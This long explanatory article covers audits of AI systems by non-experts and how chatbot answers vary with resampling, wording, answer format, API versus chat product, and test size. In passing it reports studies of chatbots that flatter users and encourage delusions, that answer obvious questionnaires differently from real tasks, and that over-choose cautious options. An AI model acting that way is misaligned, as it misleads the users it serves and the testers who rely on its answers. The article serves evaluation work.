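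The figures for judges and priests disagree sharply. The researchers don't give a percentage for judges, but judges are not on their list of the occupations that the model feminized most, which runs from receptionists at 83% down to fast food workers and nail technicians at 75%. That suggests a gap of at least 25 percentage points, or 12 pictures out of 48. The gap for priests is 17 points.

Both outlying figures came from the same pair of teenagers, who sorted everyone into male or female by overall impression. The researchers also had an "ambiguous" category, but they used it for only 4% of all pictures, so it probably explains little of the difference. The pair may have marked only some of the pictures, or marked them carelessly. The researchers also found that most judges looked feminine and most priests masculine, so the pair were right about which gender was more common in each job.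 Their figures support the claim that the model tends to draw judges as women, but not the claim that it always does.

Only two groups reported anything about race, although it was half of the hypothesis. One teenager found that all the rappers had darker skin than in the original photos. The researchers tried to mark skin tone as well, but dropped the measure after a trial on 240 pictures in which they agreed with each other only about half the time. They instead marked whether the person appeared to belong to a different racial group than in the original photo, and found such a change in 60% of the rappers and 13% of all pictures. This neither confirms nor refutes the teenager's finding about skin tone.

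### From "looks older" to wrinkles

Nobody had planned to study age, but five of the six groups reported on it. The researchers knew of no other audit of bias in images that had reported on age. In their own count, age changed most often, with wrinkles or gray hair appearing or disappearing in 46.75% of the pictures.

At first, several groups simply marked people as older or younger. One participant, Selena, objected that "what 'older' means is kind of subjective", and another, Ziyi, suggested counting pictures with wrinkles and gray hair instead. Their group used the same approach for gender, counting facial hair on rappers and makeup on nail technicians. Someone else could apply this criterion much more easily than that of another participant, who gave each picture a masculinity and femininity score from zero to 100.

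The researchers, who were professional auditors, had the same problem. They first marked whether each person looked more masculine or more feminine than in the original photo, roughly as several of the teenagers had, and agreed on only 51% of the trial pictures. For concrete signs such as wrinkles, they agreed on 76% to 92%. They then replaced the vague measures with a simpler question, whether the person's apparent gender or race had changed, which was much the same remedy the teenagers had found with a few days' experience. Their chance-corrected agreement on this question averaged 0.65, which they describe as substantial.

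Countable signs make a test more reliable, but they can weaken its construct validity, because wrinkles, for example, are an imperfect measure of age. The researchers counted smile lines as wrinkles, and one of the four prompts asked for a happy person. They found wrinkles on 95.8% of news anchors, the same share as for presidents, which may reflect smiling more than age. They also counted stubble as facial hair, which could account for the whole difference between the 100% of rappers they recorded as having facial hair and the 95% the teenagers recorded.

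### What the agreement cannot show

The teenagers and the researchers analyzed the same pictures, so their agreement is evidence only about the fourth step, marking and counting. If the photos or prompts gave a distorted view of the model, both analyses would be distorted in the same way. The researchers also designed the workshop, chose the photos, worded the hypothesis and knew the teenagers' findings when they did their own count. The check would have been stronger if a second team, unaware of the results, had designed its own inputs to test the same hypothesis.

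The inputs have weaknesses that a recount cannot reveal. There was no neutral prompt, such as "a person at work", to show how the filter changes a face when no occupation is named. Wrinkles appeared in 40% of all pictures where the original had none, so some of the aging may come from the filter's drawing style. Comparisons between occupations are safer because the style was the same for all. For example, "STEM student" removed wrinkles more often than any other prompt.

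The choice of occupations matters as well. One group said it had analyzed the occupations where it saw the most physical change, so its figures probably overstate how common such changes are. The filter's settings could also affect the result. A participant named Horacio reran some prompts with the filter at maximum strength instead of the default and saw changes of gender that had not appeared before.

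The audit is therefore strong evidence that the model sometimes changes people's apparent gender to fit occupational stereotypes, and fairly good evidence that it does so more often for some occupations than others. It doesn't show how often this happens to TikTok's actual users, who choose different prompts and photos.

### Stretching twenty opinions over thousands of comments

Marking 1,200 pictures was too much work for the teenagers, who never got to 12 of their occupations. Lam, Gordon and colleagues tried to remove most of this work with a tool called IndieLabel (*End-User Audits*, 2022). They used it to audit Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers including *The New York Times* use Perspective API to help moderate comments (Stanford HAI, *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits*, 2022).

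A user of IndieLabel first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the whole range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and acceptable, where opinions are most informative. The tool then predicts how the user would rate thousands of other comments through collaborative filtering, the technique that recommends films based on what viewers with similar taste enjoyed. It compares the user's ratings with the individual ratings that the developers had collected to train the toxicity model. If the user's ratings resemble those of certain raters, the tool predicts that the user would agree with them about other comments too.

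This takes about 30 seconds. The user then picks a topic, and the tool shows where Perspective's scores differ from the predicted opinions. The user can read the comments in question, choose examples and write a report for the developers. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

The 17 non-technical participants rediscovered problems that experts had already reported and raised others that had received little attention. They found that the model missed veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma and wrongly flagged slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Stanford HAI adds that participants found the model flagged too many comments on sensitive topics such as race and sexual assault.

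Participants sometimes disagreed. Some thought a slur for people with intellectual disabilities was a problem only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. IndieLabel only measures how far the system departs from one person's standards, so it doesn't settle such disputes.

Prediction errors matter most when someone wants to state a rate. Suppose a user would disagree with the system on 50 of 1,000 comments, and the tool predicts the user's verdict correctly 90% of the time. It would find 45 of the real disagreements, but it would also list 95 comments on which the user and the system agree. About two thirds of the 140 listed disagreements would be the tool's own errors. The user can remove these by reading the comments before reporting them, which works well for finding examples of failure, but a percentage taken straight from the tool's chart would still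 be unreliable. The predictions may also be worst for people whose views few of the original raters shared, who may have the most to add.

In *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, Lam, Pan and colleagues announced a public version of IndieLabel that lets users send their reports to a database of AI vulnerabilities.

### Comparing two prompts side by side

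IndieLabel needs many existing ratings, which an image generator or a chatbot may not have. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool for auditing image generators by comparison instead. The user enters two prompts and sees the resulting pictures side by side. The tool also shows examples from expert audits and the topics other users have covered. A form for reporting harm asks what the user observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

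The researchers had designed the form after watching 11 adults, most of them new to image generators, use an ordinary interface to look for harmful pictures. All 11 struggled to explain what was wrong, even when they sensed that something was. One compared pictures of "rich people" and "poor people" and noticed that all the poor people were dressed in the same style, but couldn't say why that was a problem.

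In the main study, 45 university students used WeAudit to test the image generator Stable Diffusion. Each worked alone for 40 minutes, and 17 chose to join a three-week forum discussion of the findings afterward. The students submitted 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the pictures for "Indian people", which were clearly of better quality.

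The 74% figure shows that people can easily learn to test by comparison, but not that they do so naturally, because the tool gave them a comparison page. A comparison is also better evidence of bias than a single answer, as with the forum's symmetry test.

The reports give little evidence of how often Stable Diffusion produces such pictures. The students explored five sets of prompts for every report they submitted. Each prompt produces only a few pictures, so two prompts will sometimes give noticeably different results by chance, and someone who reports the most striking of five comparisons will tend to pick one of these. Nobody reran the reported prompts to see whether the differences persisted.

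To verify the reports, Deng and colleagues asked 84 crowdworkers only whether they could understand why the reporter found the pictures harmful, and on average 80% said they could. When they could not, it was usually because the writing was unclear. In a few cases, all the researchers understood the harm but most of the crowdworkers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of minorities who were scarce among the crowdworkers. If so, a majority vote would be a poor way to filter reports of problems that outsiders overlook.

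Ten people who evaluate generative AI for a living, mostly at large US technology companies, reviewed the results. All ten said the reports helped them understand the harms that users perceived, and several wanted the comparison page for their own teams. "I learned so much just from skimming through all these reports," one said. They also asked for a severity rating and help analyzing large numbers of reports. Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret. The reviews are good evidence that non-experts can write reports that professionals want to read, but weaker evidence that the reports lead to improvements, because the professionals were reviewing a system that wasn't theirs to fix.

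### How organizers steer what people test

WeAudit's users attached 205 labels to identify the groups that problems affected, of which 37% were for race and 32% for gender. Stable Diffusion's worst problems may involve race and gender, but the researchers' examples probably also influenced what users reported. One student looked at an example that compared professional with unprofessional hairstyles and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional headshots. Students who viewed more examples submitted more reports per prompt (a correlation of 0.77), but many of those reports were direct variations on the examples.

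A workshop with 17 teenagers shows this influence more clearly. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked them to "break" an image generator, an image search and a search bar's suggestions by getting an output that was wrong, that they disagreed with or that could hurt people. The teenagers tried again after a 15-minute lesson on bias in AI. Prompts about identity, such as race, gender or occupation, rose from 11% to 48% of the total. Prompts that checked facts fell from 17% to 5%, and the share of problems the teenagers classed as misinformation fell from 40% to 23%.

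The audit had no comparison group, and the teenagers may have turned to new topics in the second round partly because they had used up their first ideas. But such a large change so soon after a lesson on bias suggests that the lesson caused much of it. Anyone who read only the second round's results might conclude that bias was these systems' main problem. The mix of problems found in an audit like this depends heavily on what the organizers have just talked about, so it cannot show which problems are most common.

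The teenagers' individual findings held up better. They marked 32 log entries as cases where they had broken the AI, and the researchers agreed with every one, including the reasons given. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers already knew the teenagers' verdicts and "something you disagree with" is an easy standard to meet. Some findings did rest on real knowledge. A teenager who crochets saw that a generated garment had no recognizable stitches, and one who knew a lot about sharks spotted the wrong species.

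In an earlier workshop, described in *Youth as Peer Auditors* (Morales-Navarro, Kafai and colleagues, 2024), 13 teenagers audited programs that their peers had built to sort inputs into categories. The auditors rotated every five minutes so that each program received a variety of inputs. In interview tasks after the workshop, all 13 could point out possible biases and suggest what in the data or design might cause them. These tasks measured what the teenagers had learned, not whether their audits were correct.

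### Judging a system from its description

People can contribute to an audit's first two steps by saying whom a system might harm, without querying it. For *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) recruited 110 people online and gave each of them written descriptions of up to three AI systems for public services, from a set of 13. One of the systems, for example, ranks applicants for public housing. Participants rated how risky a mistake by each system would be and chose from a list the groups it might harm.

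Most participants (81.5%) named at least one of the groups the researchers expected, but on average they named only 52% of those groups. When the researchers thought a group was relevant, participants named race or ethnicity at least 86% of the time, but gender only 50%, age 43% and being a parent 29%. An audit designed by such participants would probably cover race well but parental status poorly.

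The researchers' own list is disputable, so some of the "missed" groups may reflect a difference of opinion. Participants had also watched a video on AI bias and read a fictional social worker's sample answers, which may have drawn their attention to some groups rather than others. The study provides evidence about coverage but not about how a system behaves, because nobody ran one.

The low figure for age contrasts with the TikTok audit, where the teenagers noticed age without prompting. The teenagers had the pictures in front of them, while Jackson and colleagues' participants had only a description. Looking at real outputs before choosing a hypothesis, as the teenagers did in their hour of free play, may help testers find what a list made in advance would leave out. The final test then needs new outputs, because a hypothesis will fit the ones that suggested it.

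### Professional audits are hard to repeat too

Professional audits are a natural standard for judging those led by non-experts, but professional findings about TikTok's video recommendations have proved hard to reproduce. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce earlier academic audits that used automated accounts posing as users. For example, one account likes certain videos while another does not, and the researchers compare what TikTok recommends to each.

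The attempt took about nine person-months. One of the earlier papers linked to a code repository that was missing or inaccessible. Another published incomplete code, and some descriptions left out basics such as how long the accounts watched each video. In some earlier setups, the accounts spent less time on the videos they were supposed to be interested in than on other videos, which could have pushed TikTok's recommendations in the opposite direction from what the auditors intended.

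The results had also changed by early 2025, more than three years after one of the original audits. Watching a video now had the strongest effect on recommendations, whereas the earlier audits had found that following the video's creator mattered most and that watching mattered about as much as liking. Two accounts that behaved identically now received feeds that were about 10% similar, compared with 35% in the earlier work.

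When Mosnar and colleagues requested their accounts' data from TikTok, most of the likes and follows were missing from the records. The accounts had used the website, which apparently doesn't register such actions properly. Following may therefore have seemed to have little effect because TikTok never took it into account, though the algorithm may also have changed. The results also depended on the measure of similarity, with a user's country looking enormously important under a strict measure but much less so under a lenient one.

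These difficulties show that audits by experts can still become outdated or impossible to repeat. They don't show that professionals are worse auditors than teenagers, since a feed that changes by the hour is much harder to audit than an image model with fixed settings, and TikTok actively blocks automated accounts. The teenagers did keep better records than some of the professionals. The researchers could recount the results only because the teenagers' spreadsheet paired every input with its output. Anyone who wants to check whether the filter has changed can run the same prompts and photos again.

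### How much of the success belongs to the organizers

A skeptic could say, with good reason, that these studies show what researchers can do with non-experts as assistants. The teenagers produced about 30 tests per group in the first week. In the second, after the researchers pooled the groups' work and gave them photos and a spreadsheet, they produced 1,200 orderly tests. A facilitator suggested to one teenager that counting changes would be better than describing them. In the study that preceded WeAudit, only one of the 11 adults drew on personal experience before the researchers told them to.

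But the participants also contributed ideas that the organizers had not supplied. Kayden's comparison of tennis and basketball players led to the hypothesis. The teenagers also chose to look at age, to compare nail technicians and rappers, and to count wrinkles. IndieLabel's makers built it to reveal disagreement, but they did not tell anyone to look for reclaimed slurs. Such contributions are the main reason to involve non-experts. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), which concerns audits of search results, gives another reason, that auditors who sell their services may be reluctant to challenge the companies they audit.

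None of the studies shows how much the participants and the structured method each contributed, because none compared similar people with and without the structure, or experts and non-experts using the same tool. The change between the teenagers' two weeks comes closest, but they had also gained a week of practice. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on designing audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, lists how best to support such auditors as an open challenge. The evidence so far suggests that non-experts can carry out a sound method when someone gives it to them, but there is little evidence on whether they would devise one themselves.

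A shop owner can easily borrow much of that method, but will find it harder to replace the outsider who notices that a hypothesis is vague or that a neutral case is missing. An employee who had no part in writing the test could fill some of that role.

Most of these audits also looked for social bias, a subject on which ordinary people's experience gives them unusual expertise. Someone from Pakistan can notice how a model depicts Pakistanis, and members of a community know which slurs it has reclaimed. The teenager who crochets had similar expertise in stitches. A patient testing a medical chatbot may have no such expertise in whether a dose is safe. The patient could follow the same five steps and produce an equally organized spreadsheet, but would not know which answers to mark as wrong.

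## How wording, format and chance change the answer

A tester who knows the right answer can still draw the wrong conclusion from a chatbot's reply. In February 2026, a puzzle spread across social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. They should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. Skeptics took the screenshots as proof that AI isn't very intelligent, but the same model may answer differently when someone asks again, rewords the question, asks for another kind of reply or uses the model through another product.

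### Asking again

A language model writes its answer one small piece at a time. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next piece, then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Changing one word early in the answer can lead to a different conclusion. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) notes that the answers of models accessed over the cloud vary somewhat from run to run even when the temperature is zero.

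In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the car-wash question to each model once and then ten more times, with no other instructions. Every model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run 11 models chose correctly, but only five did so in all ten repeats.

| Model | First answer | "Drive" in ten more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Drive | 10 |
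| GPT-5 | Drive | 7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Drive | 5 |
| Sonar | Drive | 0 |
| GLM-4.7 | Walk | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Walk | 0 |

For 37 of the 53 models, the first answer matched all ten later ones (32 always said "walk" and five always said "drive"). The first answer was unreliable for the other 16, making some look better than they were and others worse. Someone who asks only once can't tell which group a model belongs to.

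Wunderlich also had 10,000 people answer under the same forced choice, and 71.5% said drive. That figure is close to GPT-5's seven out of ten, but it measures how many people answered correctly rather than how often one model did.

A user can detect this kind of variation by sending exactly the same message several times, each time in a new conversation. Repeating it in the same conversation doesn't work, because the first answer becomes part of the input for the second. The shop owner could send the message about the 45-day-old kettle five times. If even one reply contained the forbidden promise, the owner would know that the assistant can make it, though estimating how often would take more runs.

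Newer models still have this problem, even on easy tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in families of four closely related versions. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. The same five averaged 86% when a family counted as correct only if the model got all 16 attempts right, four at each version.

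Models with similar scores on a single try can differ widely in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score, which counts only prompts that a model gets right on every run. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter score came from prompts that a model got wrong every time, and half from prompts that it got right on only some runs. Repeating a prompt would reveal unreliable answers only in the second group.

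These figures don't measure how often the models fail in everyday use, because the researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in a test panel had failed. Misreading pictures accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. On families without pictures, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on the strict measure. These text results are probably more relevant to a shop that handles only written messages, although none of the tasks resembles a refund request.

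### Asking on another day

When testers repeat a question over several weeks, the answers can change for reasons besides chance. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then marked the repeated answers to 22 questions, some simple and others on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five criteria was consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

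Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current, or gave the rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied to the whole country. The charity also checked the facts, because repeating the questions daily wouldn't expose a chatbot that gives the same outdated figure every day.

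A change between Sunday and Monday could be due to chance, an update to the model, or new information on the web. In an earlier trial, Full Fact found 39 major errors in five months, and some chatbots later corrected themselves, often citing the charity's fact checks. Those corrections were probably due more to what the chatbots could find online than to random sampling. A tester can ask the same question several times each day to help separate chance from a real change. If Sunday's answers differ from each other, a different answer on Monday doesn't show that anything has changed.

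### Rewording the question

The probability of each word in a model's answer depends on the exact text of the request, including details that a person would ignore. Early language models were extremely sensitive to such details. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of test questions, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, and found large effects on scores. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews this work, also cites a 2024 study in which Llama-2-70B-chat's scores differed by 45 points between the best and worst wordings of the same requests.

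Part of this effect came from the grading. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions. Under older scoring methods, which compare the probabilities of the listed options or look for an answer in a fixed form, one small model's accuracy on school science questions ranged from 25% to 90%. When an AI judge compared the meaning of each reply with the right answer, accuracy barely varied between versions, and the standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. The model could answer most of the questions correctly, but the older methods had not detected this.

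This is good news for non-experts who read the replies themselves, because they can recognize a right answer in unexpected words. An AI judge is less sure to remove the problem, because it may be sensitive to the wording of its own instructions (*JudgeSense*, 2026).

However, individual answers can change even when the average score is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark, and for 73% of the questions all 12 versions led to the same verdict. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, the figure was 52%. Gains on some questions and losses on others cancel out in a benchmark score, but someone who asks a single question gets whichever answer their wording happens to produce. The experiment varied the instructions and answer format but not the question itself, so it provides little evidence about what happens when customers describe the same problem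 in different ways.

Two studies of behavior fit this distinction between averages and single answers. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gave four models a choice between rescuing a living thing and an object, and found no statistically reliable shift in their overall choices across 262 reworded prompts. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested whether a model that holds firm under pressure still does so when the same challenge is reworded. Verdicts on whether a model held firm agreed only moderately across versions, although the broad ranking of models was stable. The second study is closer to the shop owner's worry about customers who plead.

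Typing errors seem to lower a model's accuracy more than careful rephrasing does. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many percentage points each model's accuracy fell under the most harmful change of each type.

| Change to the question | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
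| Typos, split words, extra spaces and similar | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

Both models date from 2025, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, which probably made it look worse. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made some questions easier by tidying their wording. More seriously, the researchers ran each version only once, so some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may be chance.

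A non-expert can avoid that mistake by first repeating the original message to see how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. They can then write several rewordings before reading any more replies, and repeat each of those too. A difference between wordings matters only if it is larger than the variation within each one. The rewordings must also keep the facts the same. "I bought it 45 days ago" and "I've had it about a month" sound alike, but the second could describe a purchase that still qualifies for a refund.

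Testing one rewording of a question is often not enough to reveal a failure. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into families of four versions and ran each version six times. For the 12 best models, most of the families with any failure (61% to 85%, depending on the model) had failures in only one version, and the model answered the other three correctly on every run. Different models often failed the same version, so some versions may simply have been harder. The researchers also changed names, picture layouts and sometimes the right answer, so the versions weren't pure paraphrases. Still, a tester who had tried only one or two of the four could easily have concluded that the model had no difficulty.

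### Changing one fact

Rewording a question can show that an answer is stable, but a stable right answer may still rest on bad reasoning. In the car-wash test, Sonar first correctly recommended driving, but its reason was that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. It repeated this argument in all ten later runs but concluded each time that the person should walk.

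Li and colleagues propose pairing each question with one in which a changed fact reverses the right answer. For example, someone who only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash should walk. Like the deserving customers in the refund test, this case catches a model that always gives the cautious answer. The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and had people check them. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Wunderlich's test, was almost always right when the hidden requirement applied. When it didn't apply, the model chose the more cautious option 18% of the time, compared with 10% for the human raters. All ten models tested were wrong more often when the requirement didn't apply than when it did. The test forced a choice and didn't allow replies such as "it depends", so the rates may differ in ordinary conversation.

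GPT-OSS-120B said "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten repeats, but in a separate experiment by Li and colleagues it preferred driving under all six wordings. Their car wash was 100 meters away, and they measured the probability of each option instead of having the model write out a reason. Any of these differences could explain the reversal. They then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. Distance should matter only for the coffee shop, but it changed the model's preference similarly for both trips. The model got the car wash right because it had little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

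Failing a trick question is evidence that a model can overlook information it has, but only weak evidence that it lacks the information. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 requests that hide an impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, among distracting numbers. Models that went along with a request often identified the obstacle when asked about it without the distracting task.

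### Multiple choice, questionnaires and obvious tests

People often test a chatbot's opinions with a questionnaire written for humans, such as a political-orientation test, because it comes with ready-made questions and a scoring method. Röttger and colleagues (2024) gave models the Political Compass Test, which asks people how far they agree with a series of statements. The models' answers changed when they no longer had to pick one of the listed options, and changed again when they wrote freely about the same issues. A model's score may therefore reflect how the tester made it answer more than what it writes when a user asks about taxes.

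Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, examined this problem more thoroughly by giving 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They first checked whether the answers were stable. Rewording the statements made little difference, and most models were about as consistent as the 150 people who took the same tests. Reversing the order of the answer options, so that the scale began with "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree", had a much larger effect. One small model then kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

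The researchers then compared the scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks:

- For sexism, they wrote reference letters for men and women.
- For racism, they recommended neighborhoods to Black and White users who were otherwise identical.
- For morality, they gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

The questionnaire scores predicted behavior poorly in all three cases. For sexism and racism, the models that scored as least prejudiced tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, but it filled reference letters for women with words about warmth and generosity, which can hurt applicants for senior jobs.

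The scores had looked trustworthy by another common check, because models that scored higher on sexism also tended to score higher on racism, as people do. A tester who stopped there would have missed that this pattern didn't carry over to real use.

The comparison is limited because it used one task for each quality, and most of the models were small by current standards. Counting stereotyped words in a letter may also measure something different from agreement with hostile statements about women. Even if it does, the result is a reason not to use the questionnaire to decide whether a model can write fair reference letters.

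Jung and colleagues suggest that the models' answers may depend on how obvious the test is. A statement like "Women are too easily offended" can trigger safety training that a request for a reference letter does not. The sensitive wording is enough to cause this, even if the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

A model may also have learned the answer to a famous question. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, said people could no longer use the car-wash example because "It's been learned." Models can still have the weakness that the question exposed. When Li and colleagues asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models recommended driving an average of only 46% of the time.

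The best way to check for a format effect is to test the same issue in a realistic conversation. The Free Republic committee could ask for a letter to a senator about a hidden gift, once for each party, and compare the letters with the answers to its direct questions. The shop owner could have the customer chat about the kettle for a few messages before asking for the refund, without mentioning "policy".

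### The chat product and the programming interface

Most published tests reach a model through its programming interface, or API, which lets software send requests directly. Most people use a chat product such as the ChatGPT app instead. The two can behave differently even when they carry the same model name, because a chat product adds several layers between the user and the model:

- Hidden instructions from the company come before the user's message.
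- Memory and personal settings can add information from earlier conversations.
- Routing may send different requests to different versions of the model.
- Tools such as web search can supply new material.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Each question went through the API and the chat interface within seconds of each other, and was repeated five times. Answers through the API were on average 3.4 percentage points more accurate and 2.1 points more consistent. For ChatGPT, the accuracy gap was about as large as the gap between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. The companies don't disclose exactly which model answers in the chat product, so some of the gap may come from comparing slightly different models.

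The researchers turned off memory and, where possible, web search, so the gap may well be larger for people who leave them on. Neither adding publicly circulated copies of the hidden instructions to the API requests nor changing the settings reliably closed the gap.

The car-wash question is a small example of how instructions can change an answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never answered it correctly in 20 attempts without added instructions, but answered correctly in 85% of attempts when told to set out the situation and the task first. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tried the same technique on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The short instruction alone produced 20 right answers out of 20. When it was placed inside two longer sets of instructions, of the kind that companies put in real products, it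 produced no right answers with one set and six with the other. A user of such a product would see the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

Memory can have a similar effect. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025) compared answers in real users' chat sessions with answers from a model that had no history, and found that the same question could get different replies. The British consumer group Which? found that even two Google products, the Gemini chatbot and the AI summaries in search results, could give conflicting answers.

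It is hard to predict whether a model will behave worse through the API or in the chat product, particularly when the behavior develops over a long conversation. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had an AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 56 conversations of 20 turns each. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattery and encouraging delusions, through the API as in the chat product. ChatGPT-5 showed more in the chat product, but the gap was smaller. The two people who graded each conversation agreed only moderately, but the main results were the same whichever grader's scores the researchers used. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) also found that seven models scored differently on psychological questionnaires by each route, with less hostility through the API.

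People should therefore test the version their conclusion is about. Someone deciding whether to trust the ChatGPT app should use the app, with their usual plan, model and memory settings. To find out what other people would see, they should use a new account or turn off personalization. The shop owner should type the test messages into the chat window that customers use, because the supplier may have added its own instructions. The API is more convenient for sending hundreds of messages, but the owner can use its results to draw conclusions about the shop's assistant only if a sample of the same messages gives similar results in the chat window.

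Neither route stays the same for long. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API model again two months later, its behavior had reversed. Companies often update models without announcing it, so the shop owner should save the date with every reply.

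## How many cases a test needs

Suppose the shop owner sends the assistant ten messages asking for forbidden refunds, each about a different situation, and it declines all ten. The assistant may never promise such refunds, or it may promise them fairly often and have declined these ten by luck. Simple arithmetic is enough to estimate how high its failure rate could be, assuming that the ten messages are a random sample of the forbidden requests customers make, that the owner marks every reply correctly, and that no result affects another.

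### What a clean record rules out

If the assistant fails on a share p of such requests, it passes one with probability 1 − p and ten in a row with probability (1 − p)¹⁰. If p is 10%, the chance of ten passes is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a clean record would be no surprise. If p is 26%, the chance is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Statisticians conventionally rule out a failure rate if it would give the observed result less than a 5% chance, so ten passes rule out only rates above 26%. This figure is a one-sided 95% bound, which means that if someone calculates such bounds for many tests, at least 95% of the bounds will be correct.

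To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the owner needs 299 passes without a failure. A system that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99ⁿ chance of passing n cases in a row, and this chance first drops below 5% at 299 cases. If one message fails, the owner needs 472 passes out of 473 to support the same claim, according to a calculation in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026).

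Medical researchers use a shortcut for this called the rule of three. If n patients show no side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to AI safety tests and concludes that tests of ordinary size can rule out common harms but not very rare ones. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harm.

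Small tests also miss real problems. An assistant that fails on 5% of messages has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of getting through 20 messages without a failure.

### Error bars for a score

When an assistant passes some messages and fails others, the owner needs a confidence interval, a range of true pass rates that are compatible with the result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how AI researchers can calculate one. Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger set that the tester could have asked. If a model passes a share s of n questions, the standard error, which measures how far the score typically strays from the true rate by chance, is

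√(s(1 − s)/n),

and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

This works for the large benchmarks Miller had in mind, but not for the owner's ten messages. If the assistant passes eight, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/10), or 12.6 percentage points, and the interval runs from 55% to an impossible 105%. If it passes all ten, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, even though ten passes can't prove the assistant perfect.

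Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that such failures are part of a wider problem. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the large-sample formula.) They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions with known pass rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval did so only 92.5% of the time on 100-question tests, and less often on smaller ones. They don't dispute the formula for benchmarks with thousands of questions.

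For a single pass rate, they recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which statisticians have used since 1927. The Wilson interval includes every true pass rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the score. If a system passes on eight of ten messages, its score is 80% and the interval runs from 49% to 94%. At a true rate of 49%, the standard error for ten messages is √(0.49 × 0.51/10), or 15.8 points, and 1.96 times that is 31 points, the distance from 49% to 80%. The same calculation gives the upper limit of 94%.

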